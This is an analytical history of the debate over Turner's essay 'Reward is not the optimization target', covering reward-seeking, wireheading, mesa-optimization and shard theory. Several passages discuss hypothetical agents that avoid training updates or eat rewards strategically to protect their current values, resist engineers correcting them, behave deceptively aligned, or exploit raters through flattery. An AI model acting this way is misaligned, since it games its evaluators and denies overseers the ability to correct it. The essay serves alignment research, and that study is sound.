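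He then replies with an example in which, throughout training, an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Any selection for reward is then equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Turner expects that, in practice, many things will coincide with reward in this way. As long as they do, an agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants to reach the goal.

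By this argument, if an agent that tracks reward and one that tracks the task earn the same reward in training, selection can't favour either. Which one emerges then depends on other factors, such as what the network already represents or which computations are easiest to learn. But the two agents earn the same reward only if reward and task coincide exactly. When a sensor registers a photograph as a full bin, or a human evaluator prefers a flattering answer to a true one, the agent that tracks reward will outscore the one that tracks the task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that training would therefore tend to select for reward-seeking.

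Turner raises a further difficulty for his own view in his answers to anticipated questions. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task might reinforce computations about reward, while only mazes reinforce the computations for solving mazes. Reward-seeking could then build up faster than any one task-related value. Turner replies that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that reward is only one possible motive for doing them. He is right about the selection, but his reply leaves open the original worry, which was about what a network learns most readily when many tasks have one thing in common.

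### Why an agent might refuse to wirehead

Turner gives one direct argument for the prediction. Suppose training has already produced an intelligent agent that cares about putting trash away. The agent foresees that pressing the reward button would reinforce button-pressing, so that it would gradually come to care about the button and neglect the trash. That would be a bad result by its current goals, so it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning works for most other goals the agent might have. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for a similar reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, does not want to become a person who cares only about stimulation.

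An agent would avoid pressing its reward button to protect its other values only if it acquired those values before a strong interest in reward. Turner expects that order because he thinks an agent will come to optimize something that accompanied reward in the past before it could come to optimize reward itself, though he says he holds the underlying model weakly. The agent must also care about future outcomes, which a robot made only of reflexes would not, and understand its own training well enough to foresee that pressing the button would change its values. That danger exists only while pressing the button still changes the agent's parameters.

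Pope points out in a footnote that the agent would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. He classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The distinction is sound, but the owners would lose control of the button either way. An agent that refuses to wirehead because it wants to keep its current values has the same reason to resist engineers who want to correct those values.

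The evidence from humans is also mixed. Turner grants that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake and that many seem to care about it weakly, and he calls this the strongest remaining evidence for agents that value reward intrinsically. He also guesses that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry. That choice is very close to the one he uses to define a reward optimizer. But he doesn't think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing, and he says he doesn't know how they relate, so the example doesn't clearly support either side.

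### The hedges and the later corrections

Turner is more cautious in his answers to possible objections than in his opening. He says that the choice of algorithm might matter for the prediction, and that there may be one that trains agents to optimize reward. He doesn't think the choice matters for the reinforcement claim, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. He also warns that he is describing changes to a network in English sentences about pizza and trash, and that real gradients may not correspond neatly to human concepts. By the end, he says that he can't rule out agents that strongly value reward, but that they are not "the overdetermined default outcome". He asks for detailed accounts of how training might produce them.

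Turner's practical conclusions are firmer. He argues that any reasoning that starts from reward optimization is suspect until someone supports it in another way. He also argues that wireheading was never a likely problem without a specific account of how training would make pursuing reward a main factor in an agent's decisions. Finally, he says researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and ask instead how to grow good cognition inside the agent. The first conclusion is the best supported because it follows from the definitional claim alone, while the other two also depend on the prediction. Turner still sees some use in asking what training selects for, mostly to come up with possible failures before checking whether the mechanics of training could produce them.

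On 15 November 2022 Turner corrected his account of credit assignment. He had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. From this he had concluded that an agent that doesn't think about reward before getting it will not become a reward optimizer, because there would be no computations about reward for credit assignment to strengthen. In the correction he wrote that this picture of reinforcement "is not true in general".

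A simple network shows what was wrong with it. Suppose one unit in the robot's network becomes active when reward is likely, but its connection to the grasping routine has a weight of zero, so it has no influence on the robot's decision to grab a can. If the grab earns a reward, the gradient for that connection is generally not zero, because a positive weight there would have made the grab more likely. The update can therefore connect the prediction of reward to the action for the first time. In the revised essay, Turner allows for this and calls it "only one possible direction of value formation". He still thinks that an agent moves towards reward optimization most directly if thoughts about reward already drive its decisions, but he no longer treats this as the only way. He left the original reasoning in the passage about the cognition-updater button, where it now supports a much weaker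 conclusion than the one he draws.

On 18 September 2023 Turner added a note at the top that limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. The body still says that the main lessons apply in general, and in a later revision he says that he expects similar conclusions for model-based algorithms, with AIXI as a likely exception. He suspects that whether the conclusions hold depends on how much of an agent's computation at run time is search. They would then apply better to a network that has learned good habits than to a planner that compares thousands of possible futures by their predicted reward.

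With the note added, *Reward is not the optimization target* no longer contradicts Bostrom about value-learning systems with rich models of the world, though it still contradicts his general conclusion about any reinforcement agent. Its argument still covers language models trained with PPO, but not Cohen's planner.

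## 2022 to 2024: the objection that training selects for reward-seeking

In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback, agreed that trained policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything. He also agreed that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in whatever direction improves its score, won't find optimal policies. But he thought Turner had given little reason to expect gradient descent to miss reward-seeking in particular, and that Turner's prediction was much too strong.

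### Why reward-seeking should score higher

Christiano considers a system that understands the world well. It could choose the actions it predicts will complete the task, or the actions it predicts will be rewarded. When the reward is accurate, both methods choose the same actions. When a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, only the second method gets the reward. A system that predicts its rewards well therefore never gets less reward by aiming for it and sometimes gets more, so Christiano expects gradient descent to favour this approach over time. He adds that the argument applies equally to small fragments of a policy, so it doesn't require the network to have a single overarching goal.

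The update rule from the trash robot example gives a rough idea of how strong this pressure is. Suppose a network answers each question using one of two habits, $T$ (do the task) or $R$ (do what will be rewarded). It uses $R$ with probability $p$, and $R$ earns $\delta$ more reward on average. With a learning rate of 1, the average update raises the score of $R$ relative to $T$ by

$$\Delta(z_R - z_T) = 2p(1-p)\,\delta$$

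If raters make an exploitable mistake on 5% of questions, and each mistake is worth one point to $R$, then $\delta = 0.05$. A network that starts out using $R$ 1% of the time then takes about 1,100 average updates to reach 50%. If the raters make such a mistake on only one question in a thousand, it takes about 54,000. If they make none, the network's use of $R$ stays at 1%. With mistakes on 5% of questions, a network that starts out using $R$ only 0.1% of the time takes about 10,000 updates to reach 50%, and one that never uses $R$ won't start, however many mistakes the raters make.

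Christiano's argument depends on $\delta$ being above zero, which he thinks is true in any realistic training setup. He called the higher score a "strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" of what gradient descent learns, though he granted that this isn't a theorem. Turner's reply is mostly about $p$. He said that the selection argument gives a reason why reward-seeking *should* arise but doesn't trace the causal chain by which it would. The formula makes that chain clear for a network that already has habit $R$ and sometimes uses it, but a real network has to build the habit first.

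Christiano's best point about how training could build reward-seeking is a comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If training can only strengthen thoughts that a network already has, he asked, how did GPT-3 come to use the meanings of words and not just statistical associations between them? Turner first replied that predicting text gives the network an exact gradient towards the right word, whereas reinforcement learning only gives feedback on the actions it happened to try. He also argued that a network learning to solve mazes has to tell exits from walls to choose the right turn, but doesn't have to represent the memory register that stores its reward. He later said that reasons like Christiano's had led him to correct his account of credit assignment that November.

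That is a good reason to expect a maze-solver to represent mazes. The argument is weaker when the network must understand what determines its reward in order to do the task. A chatbot, for example, has to model what people want and how they will react to its answers, and a model of their reactions is close to a model of its reward.

Turner and Christiano also had different failures in mind. Turner's standard case is a reward button, which an agent may never press and so never learn to value. He told Christiano that an agent forced to wirehead would become a wireheader, and that his claim was therefore mostly about exploration. Christiano had already argued that no special exploration is needed, because reward and task diverge even in ordinary, intended behaviour unless designers take "extraordinary pains". A model can learn that raters like flattery by flattering someone once, without discovering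 a button.

Cotra had proposed a way to test claims of this kind in the appendices to her essay on the blog Cold Takes. A sceptic would first show that a pretrained model has some capability, such as recognizing the colour red. The sceptic would then describe training that rewards using it, such as for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that the model would learn to do something else, such as approach purple ones. Cotra expected most people, including those much more optimistic than she was, to think this would be very hard to do. She is probably right, but the experiment tests only whether training overlooks a rewarded skill that the model already has, not which of two motives the model acquires when both lead it to the red object.

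### What human values can show

Turner had pointed out that people learn from reward but mostly don't pursue it for its own sake. Christiano considered this weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that gets reward. He doubted, for example, that reinforcement alone could explain the details of people's fear of death or their wish for their children to succeed. If evolution wired in some of these concerns more directly, they could keep people from wireheading, and a network without them might behave differently.

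He also found the analogy with evolution less convincing than Turner did. He wrote that people do seem to want thriving grandchildren fairly strongly, and that further selection would strengthen that desire.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the human brain as a kind of model-based reinforcement learner, defended a narrower version of the comparison. The code for a model-based agent also has many parts besides the reward calculation, including one that learns to predict observations, yet people still call the whole thing a reinforcement learning agent. Byrnes conceded that the brain has innate circuits, such as those that regulate heart rate. But he thought the reward people get within their lifetimes has an outsized influence on what they come to want.

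Even on Byrnes's view, humans show only that learning from reward *can* produce creatures with other goals. He said that in Turner's place he would have claimed that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. Christiano's objection also creates a problem for his own side, because reward isn't the only thing that shapes a language model either. Pretraining on human writing might give it concerns other than reward, as innate circuits may do for people.

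### Can an agent protect its first values?

Byrnes thought Christiano had underrated exploration. Like Turner, he pointed out that no agent can safely try everything, so designers will want one that can foresee bad outcomes and avoid them. The same foresight might keep it from ever wireheading, much as a person can decide not to take an addictive drug.

Christiano answered that incomplete exploration wouldn't plausibly lead an agent to learn "task completion" instead of "reward" unless the reward function matched the task perfectly in practice. He called this an extremely strong condition and said he would have expected Turner to mention it if the whole essay depended on it.

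Byrnes then described how an agent might keep pursuing a task even if its reward function did not match the task perfectly. Early in training, reward and task completion usually occur together. After a few successes the agent might come to want the task done, reward, or both, and Byrnes said it is hard to predict which. Suppose it wants the task done, and by the time reward and task completion diverge it is intelligent, aware of its situation and able to influence what happens to it. It can then avoid experiences that would change its values, as in Turner's argument about refusing to wirehead. The reward function still has errors, but the agent avoids the situations where it would learn from them.

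Turner had given Christiano a similar example. An agent has so far received a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and now enters a maze with a blueberry that carries a reward of 100. It foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries and gathers fewer raspberries, so it avoids the blueberry. In the formula above, the agent itself keeps $p$ at zero, so the size of $\delta$ no longer matters.

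*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, seems to imply the opposite. By its reasoning, an agent that wants raspberries would eat the blueberry during training so that training doesn't change what it wants. A reader asked which prediction was right. Byrnes suggested that the paper mostly assumes updates at the end of each episode, which work a little like evolution, while he was imagining an agent that learns continually, as people do. Another participant added that an agent trying to preserve its values should earn as much reward as possible if training keeps or discards whole policies, but should earn reward only for doing things it already values if training strengthens particular parts of a policy.

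Policy gradient methods strengthen parts of a policy, which seems to favour Byrnes and Turner. But if an agent eats the blueberry in order to protect its interest in raspberries, the update may strengthen that reasoning, and the agent's original goal would then survive. An agent that wants to keep its values could therefore either avoid reward or seek it, depending on which thoughts the update reinforces.

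### Rare errors and constant ones

Byrnes's account works best if the reward is right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few recognizable places, as with a reward button. Another commenter pointed out that human feedback is different, because a model trained on it can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest. The agent would then have no safe region to stay in. A language model in training also doesn't usually choose its own prompts, so it can't avoid the subjects on which its raters are gullible. It could decline to flatter them, but would have to do so consistently from early in training, before it was likely to understand what flattery would do to its values.

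Byrnes agreed that a systematic advantage in reward would matter if other things were equal, but pointed out that they may not be. For example, regularization, which penalizes more complex solutions, might favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. The penalty for straying from the reference model can have a similar effect if that model rarely reasons about its raters. These considerations can outweigh a small $\delta$, but they can also favour reward-seeking. Redwood Research's later analysis, *Fitness-Seekers*, suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context because training reinforces it in more situations.

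Christiano's conclusion also depends on how the model generalizes. Suppose a model learns to agree with its users, write longer answers and sound confident because raters reward all three. It has learned to exploit the raters' mistakes, but it may have done so through three separate habits, none of which involves thinking about reward. Such a model would flatter users in the conversations it trained on but might not press a button that gave it reward. For the raters' errors to produce a model that pursues reward itself, training has to favor a general strategy of predicting reward over a collection of local habits. That becomes more likely as tasks grow more varied, the errors become harder to memorize, and the model gets better at reasoning about its evaluators. Christiano allowed that a "complex stew" of heuristics might be faster or simpler than explicitly pursuing reward.

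Christiano's objection defeats the claim that reward-seeking is an unlikely outcome that nobody had given any reason to expect. It doesn't show that reward-seeking is the usual outcome, because local habits can also produce the advantage in reward and an agent's early values may influence its later training. Byrnes didn't mean his side of the exchange as reassurance. He was glad that agents might be able to avoid wireheading permanently, but "very unhappy" that they might lock in their values before those values were exactly what their programmers wanted.

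### Agents that plan for reward

Byrnes had said he would have framed an essay like Turner's more narrowly, as about a class of model-based algorithms that in his view includes human learning. Christiano warned that if the argument applied neither to policy gradients nor to the kind of model-based control then in use, that "would be a huge caveat". In his 2023 note, Turner applied the argument to policy gradients, which left open whether it also applied to planners.

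A commenter had already objected to the raspberry example on this point. He argued that an agent able to predict how a blueberry would change it could also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible model-based agent would seek that reward. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and searches through it, would do so. Someone else replied on Turner's behalf that such an agent chooses actions using a learned value function, its own estimate of how good a situation is, which may not match the reward. Turner said he expected an AI to care about reward as a secondary value, and wasn't sure exactly when an agent would override its planner to avoid a "vice".

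In May 2023, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* pointed out that the researchers who build reinforcement learning algorithms are trying to create systems that get high reward, and that they discard methods that fail. The post predicted that a policy trained with Dreamer, a powerful model-based method, would look more like a maximizer of its reward function in a cheese-finding maze than the policies that safety researchers had trained with a less ambitious algorithm. Turner replied that he thought the selection pressure from human designers was "probably insufficient" to produce policies that care about reward, though he was interested in a possible bet about Dreamer. His doubt about motives is reasonable, because designers compare methods by their scores, and a policy that pursues cheese can score as well as one that pursues reward, at least while the cheese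 and the reward are in the same place.

Dreamer came up again in 2024, in comments on another of Turner's essays. A defender of Turner wrote that people who appeal to future algorithms have an excuse never to learn from present ones, and that the core of successful reinforcement learning algorithms had changed little in three decades. He cited research from the company Cohere in which plain REINFORCE outperformed PPO at training language models on human feedback. A critic replied that a newer version of Dreamer, DreamerV3, was a clear step towards maximizing utility and a closer match than DPO for the agents Bostrom had described. DPO trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. The critic dismissed the Cohere result on the grounds that training on human feedback doesn't give models new capabilities. Developers have since used policy gradient methods to teach language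 models mathematics and long tasks with tools, which makes that answer less convincing.

### Does AlphaZero want reward?

The sharpest disagreement was with Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern held that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2024. He and Turner argued about AlphaZero, the game-playing program that combines a neural network with search.

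Turner said that learning to evaluate positions from reward, and then searching with those evaluations, doesn't make the whole system care about reward. The system might care about something that had come with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would call a system reward-driven if most of its optimization came from searching directly on the reward. He thought AlphaZero didn't qualify because its network played extremely well even without the search.

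Gwern replied that the network is only a cache that saves the search some work. If the search runs long enough, it reaches the ends of games, where actual results replace the network's estimates and correct any errors in them. He pointed out that Go programs using this kind of search give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

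This is good evidence that the programs pursue victory rather than territory or captured pieces. It can't show whether they pursue reward rather than victory, because in Go the two are the same. The search also considers only legal moves, and none of them changes how the computer records the score. Gwern's appeal to unlimited search resembles the convergence theorems Turner had rejected, although a search that runs before every move corrects errors far faster than trial and error in the world does. Gwern and Turner were partly disagreeing about words. A planner that ranks actions by reward optimizes reward as its model represents it. Like Bostrom's agents, it would have a reason to tamper with the reward channel only if its model included that channel.

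Turner later complained that Gwern had misunderstood the limit on Turner's essay. He meant it to limit only what the essay analysed, not where its lesson applied.

### Planners inside model-free policies

Limiting the claim to model-free training is also a weaker defense of it than it seems. The longest answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward at a time. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs while the left lever gives the reward. The network learns to pull left. If the experimenter then freezes the network and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left forever. It was never pursuing reward, as Turner would predict.

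Now suppose the network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next, and it receives its past rewards as input. The same algorithm trains it while the levers are swapped many times. If the experimenter then freezes its parameters and swaps the levers again, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches. Its parameters haven't changed, so it must have learned a procedure for working out which lever gives the reward.

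A careful statistician would need about five failures to conclude that the levers had probably swapped. If the good lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the bad one 25%, a failure is three times as likely after a swap, so each failure triples the odds of one. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 99, they reach 81 to 99 after four failures and 243 to 99 after five, which is a probability of about 71%.

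A model-free algorithm can therefore train a network that models its environment and acts to get reward. According to the answer, this is standard in research on meta-learning, where systems learn how to learn, and planning algorithms can also train networks that act from habit. So knowing that a policy was trained with an algorithm such as PPO isn't enough to determine what it pursues.

The example still falls short of a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so the network never has to choose between reward and the task. According to the answer, a one-line rule that switches levers after enough failures could also replace the network, and few people would say that such a rule wants anything. The recurrent network matters because its input included reward, which let it learn to follow reward. A language model usually doesn't receive its reward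 as input during an episode, but one that writes code often receives its test results, which can be nearly the same thing.

Another answer in the thread argued that more capable agents will optimize reward more strictly, as more rational people supposedly do. A reader objected that many very rational people choose what they care about over their own pleasure. The person who had asked the question cared about the answer because, if agents do optimize reward, developers will need much more robust reward functions and much better protection against tampering.

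Developers who use best-of-$n$ sampling need robust reward functions whatever the language model's goals are. In this common technique, the language model writes $n$ answers and a separate program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The combined system searches for high reward even if the language model does not, and a larger $n$ makes it more likely to find an answer that the reward model wrongly prefers.

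## Was the claim new? The dispute with inner alignment researchers

Christiano had doubted Turner's prediction. In comments on Turner's essay, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger objected instead that a paper they had co-written, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had made the essay's basic point three years earlier. Whether they were right depends on whether they meant the claim about definitions, the claim about reinforcement, or the prediction that agents won't come to value reward.

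### Optimizers that training finds

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through network parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search, for example by comparing plans before it acts, that network is an optimizer too. They call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*. The *base objective* is the criterion the training algorithm uses to choose between systems, such as expected return, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion the network uses to choose between its own outputs.

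Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good performance. A network can therefore do well throughout training with an objective that matches the reward only there, like the maze agent that heads for red things instead of doors. The paper's term for this is *pseudo-alignment*.

The authors use a toy model to explain why training might produce a network that searches. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend. It uses $f(x)$ of them to build a network that can apply $x$ bits of its own search in any situation, and spreads the rest over $N$ situations that each require a different policy. The best choice of $x$ is

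$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that $P$ is 1,000 and that $f(x) = x^2$, an illustrative cost. With two situations the best $x$ is 1, and training supplies almost all of the 500.5 bits applied in each situation. With sixty situations the best $x$ is 30, and the network's own search supplies 30 of about 31.7 bits. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search, although the authors warn that the model relies on many questionable simplifications. They add that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it will find such a network only if a path of more or less steady improvement leads to it, a condition they call *reachability*.

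Inner alignment researchers worried most about *deceptive alignment*, where a network has learned what the base objective is but pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Such a network might reason about reward a great deal without having reward as a final goal.

### Is reward an objective?

Van Merwijk wrote that the "basic conceptual point" of Turner's essay was "entirely contained" in the paper. Hubinger said the paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent to optimize a specified reward function. He liked the essay but thought Turner was wrong to say that most alignment researchers didn't already understand this.

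Turner replied that the improbability of wireheading was only half of his essay. The other half was the reinforcement claim, that a reward function isn't a statement of how good each outcome is. In his view, calling reward the "base objective", as the paper did, still made the mistake he was trying to correct. He preferred "cognitive-update-generator". He also complained that the paper is mostly about what training selects for, not which computations an update strengthens. This complaint is largely fair, although the passage on reachability does cover what gradient descent can reach from its starting point.

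Van Merwijk asked Turner to compare two statements. In the first, a reward function is an objective, but it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations and doesn't encode the model's goal. In the second, a reward function is not an objective, and the rest is the same. Van Merwijk couldn't see that the second implied anything more about how the network works, and he later called the difference a matter of terminology. Turner compared calling a reward function an objective to calling a blue cake red.

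In a much later reply, van Merwijk argued that the paper's account of deception would make no sense without the idea of reinforcement. In that account, training strengthens an existing model because the model understands training and behaves accordingly. The account is good evidence that the authors knew reward could shape a network without becoming its goal. But someone could follow the argument without asking, as Turner wanted people to, which particular thoughts an update strengthens.

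The disagreement was about terminology, as van Merwijk said, but terminology affects what counts as success and so can affect what researchers aim for. In the paper, inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective. If the soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball ended up caring only about winning, its trainers would be pleased, but it would have failed at inner alignment because the bonus is part of the base objective. Turner's vocabulary handles this case better because it describes the bonus as something that helped to build a good player.

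*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* goes further and denies that a mesa-objective can "agree" with a base objective at all. Hubinger et al.'s definitions give this some support, because the base objective ranks whole systems while the mesa-objective ranks a single system's outputs. In simple cases, though, such as when both objectives reward the agent for reaching doors, it's clear enough what agreement would mean.

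Hubinger defended the term "objective". He argued that people often do write reward functions as objectives, and that anyone with access to AIXI could directly build an agent that maximizes such a function. Turner replied that hard-coded planners like AIXI would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### How many people had made the mistake?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, accepted Turner's central point but thought Turner had stated it "far too strongly" and overestimated how many people had got it wrong. Ngo asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with Cotra's argument. Turner said he had considered looking through her essay for disagreements. He thought it better to offer a new way of thinking than to tell people what they had been doing wrong, so readers had to work out for themselves which arguments he had undermined.

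Turner's published evidence came mainly from how reinforcement learning researchers describe their field. Besides the standard textbook, he quoted a survey in which the agent's task is to maximize "some long-run measure of reinforcement". A commenter replied that this description was correct, because researchers would replace any training algorithm that didn't do this. The wording could refer to the training algorithm or the trained policy, so it doesn't show what its authors believed about trained policies. Turner's own case is clearer, because he mistakenly believed throughout his doctorate that reward was a trained agent's goal.

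Turner also reported private conversations. A senior researcher had made the mistake when predicting the result of a particular training scenario, and had acknowledged it. Another respected researcher had apparently made the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with him. Turner said he was explaining the point every week. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said he also had to explain it often, but in his experience people understood it and hadn't applied it to some of their other reasoning about alignment. This may be why Hubinger and Turner had such different impressions of the same colleagues.

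The clearest public evidence that people made this error is in the comments on Turner's essay. One reader objected that reward "must be" what reinforcement learning agents optimize, by definition. Another wrote that an AI will, by definition, take whatever actions maximize its reward system. These comments don't show that the error was common among people who worked on alignment.

Ngo suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm optimizes from what the policy optimizes, and not talking about what "the agent" optimizes. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about each separately. He also compared Turner's complaint to telling biologists that evolution doesn't optimize genetic fitness because people don't pursue it.

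Turner had cited *Reward is enough*, a DeepMind paper about reward and intelligence, as proof of the field's confusion. He had spent fifteen minutes looking for a reinforcement learning expert who objected to it and found none. Ngo pointed out that reward could drive intelligent behaviour whether or not reward was the policy's goal. Turner reread the paper, admitted he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment. He still believed *Reward is enough* missed the key points.

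Ngo also thought it was unfair of Turner to attack the idea that reward "magically" produces thoughts about reward, because an intelligent policy that knows about machine learning will have a concept of reward anyway. Turner agreed and changed "magically" to "automatically". Ngo then argued that if agents come to value reward strongly as a means to other things, they might plausibly come to value it for its own sake, unless very different processes produce the two kinds of value. Turner's essay doesn't describe two such processes.

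### Earlier versions of the argument

The closest precursor is *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), which Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the paper on learned optimization, adapted from a talk. He wrote that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is not, in general, "optimising for its reward". He inferred that the reward function can't be the policy's objective because the policy normally doesn't receive the reward, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This doesn't follow, because people pursue many things they can't observe, including their reputations after death. A policy could likewise pursue reward using an internal representation of it.

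Mikulik expected a system's goal to differ from its reward by default, because many goals produce the same behaviour in training and because a system with limited abilities tends to learn a convenient proxy when one is available. He found this alarming: "We don't understand our AIs' objectives, and we don't know how to set them." Even if someone proved that a certain objective was safe to optimize and trained an agent on it, they would not know whether the agent had acquired that objective. The agent might appear to work correctly until an unusual situation revealed a different goal. Mikulik and his co-authors regarded the gap between reward and goal as the inner alignment problem, and they were not reassured by the idea that agents might not want reward.

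He also suggested something close to Turner's later advice to focus on growing good cognition. He thought developers might align the agent directly with its operator and treat everything else as "merely levers", instead of matching the reward to human wishes and then the agent to the reward. He called this end-to-end alignment and said it was unclear how it would work in practice.

Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) reached a similar view by looking at how engineers work. Its eighteenth section is titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler distinguished the developers, the training system, and the agents that the training system produces. He pointed out that DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games whose scores had no common scale. The researchers couldn't add the scores together as if they measured value, and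 had to keep adjusting them to provide useful training signals. Training systems also commonly pool experience from many copies of an agent running in parallel, so each copy learns from the other copies' rewards as well as its own. Drexler concluded that rewards guide training but "are not sources of value for agents", and he used reward shaping as an example, as Turner later did.

When a commenter quoted this section, Turner wrote that he should probably read the report, since it had "made these points well before I did". Drexler was less alarmed than Mikulik. He expected developers to build many specialized services, and saw the separation between developers, training systems and agents as an opportunity for control. But he warned that a system with internet access and the objective of moving money into certain accounts might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid.

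In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo described the objective function as developers' most powerful tool for shaping an agent. He wrote that it is powerful because samples drawn from it "shape that agent's motivations and cognition", not because it defines those motivations. He therefore thought researchers should worry less about an objective's extreme optima, which won't come up in training, and more about which ways of thinking the whole training setup favours. Turner agreed with the passage but thought it too mild to correct the errors he saw.

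Turner and Ngo drew different practical conclusions from this view. Turner held that there is only an inner alignment problem. Ngo called this an overcorrection, because improving the reward function is one of the few ways to influence what an agent learns. If developers stop rewarding lies, for example, they can expect more honest agents. Turner accepted this as common sense but doubted that anyone knew how more elaborate improvements to the reward would affect an agent's thinking. Ngo replied that those methods, which include using AI to help people evaluate an agent's work, could simply help people catch more lies.

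Byrnes applied the idea to agents that plan. In a 2021 essay on model-based learning, desires and wireheading, he noted that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if agents make plans to maximize future reward. Turner quoted this but thought many of the experts really believed it. In *The alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes defines inner alignment as having a value function whose estimate of a plan agrees with the reward the plan eventually brings. A planner fails at this if, for instance, it has learned to value the sight of a full bin and chooses plans that lead to full bins even when emptying them would earn more reward. This version of the argument covers algorithms that Turner later excluded from his analysis.

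### What readers learned

Olli Järviniemi's review of Turner's essay supports both sides of the dispute over whether the claim was new. He had first learned about inner alignment from the 2019 paper and popular accounts of it, and could "parrot back" the terms without understanding them. Some months later he read Turner's essay and "then it clicked". He thought it helped that he didn't have to keep track of base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and their objectives. He also liked the essay's bluntness and ranked it among the best posts of the year.

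Järviniemi later withdrew his endorsement and then restored it. He had worried about his limited knowledge of the algorithms, but decided the basic point was still correct and worth making. He regretted not saying more clearly that models might seek reward anyway, which he considered very likely in some form.

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a December 2022 version of the argument, Sam Ringer wrote that the training process uses the reward to change the model, and the model itself receives nothing. In the discussion that followed, a reader imagined a model whose reward depended on how many times the letter "e" appeared in its output. Ringer would call it a maximizer of the letter "e", not of reward. The reader thought this distinction made no difference if the model's objective and the reward function were identical. It would matter if the trainers began to reward the letter "a" instead,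 or if the model could edit its score. Ringer admitted that the available language wasn't good enough to write about such cases clearly.

Van Merwijk thought disputes like these arise when one person explains an idea and a second doesn't understand it, works it out alone, and concludes that the first explanation didn't contain it. A third person then does the same with the second person's explanation. He thought Turner was probably the second person, and pointed out that Turner's own readers kept making the mistake after reading his essay. Turner eventually reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, was "pleasantly surprised" by it, and granted that at least some people had understood these points. In his retrospective, he called his essay the most important post he wrote in 2022, but wished he had used plainer language.

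### Which claims were new

Turner's definitional claim restated earlier work. Hubinger and his co-authors had published it in 2019. So had Drexler, and so had Mikulik, who stated it as directly as Turner later did. Turner's contribution was to explain it in a way that reached people like Järviniemi.

Drexler had already said that rewards direct training and are not units of value, and Ngo had said that they shape an agent's thinking. Turner combined these ideas, stopped calling reward an objective, and asked which computations each reward strengthens. This question was more specific than anything in the earlier works, though his first answer was partly wrong, as he acknowledged in his November 2022 correction.

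The prediction was mostly new. Earlier writers had said that an agent *need not* pursue its reward, and Mikulik expected some mismatch, but none of them argued in print that reward would fail to become a primary goal. Van Merwijk said he had been telling people for a while, though not on LessWrong, that agents generally won't wirehead unless their training environment gives them the option. Turner added the argument that an agent would protect the values it acquired first. Christiano had challenged this part of the essay most strongly, and the 2019 papers contained little that Turner could use to defend it.

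## Late 2022: the shard theory group and its account of values

*Reward is not the optimization target* mainly described what training on reward does not do. *Shard theory* is Turner and Pope's account of what agents do come to want. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that an agent learned through past reinforcement and that is active only in certain contexts. Someone whose mouth waters when they pass a certain bakery, but who otherwise never thinks about cake, has something like a cake shard.

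### The group and its essays

In 2022 Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. *Shard Theory* (2022), credited to Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, collected twelve essays, including the one on reward. A wider group, Team Shard, worked under the researcher John Wentworth in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. David Udell wrote *Shard Theory: An Overview* there in August 2022, describing the theory as a research programme to explain how an agent's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns, in people as well as machines.

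The group commented on one another's drafts and argued with critics in the comments on the published essays. They reasoned mostly from neuroscience, everyday psychology and the mechanics of training, not from their own experiments. They largely adopted Steven Byrnes's picture of the brain. One commenter called shard theory mostly "a sexy name" for that picture, and the group readily acknowledged his influence.

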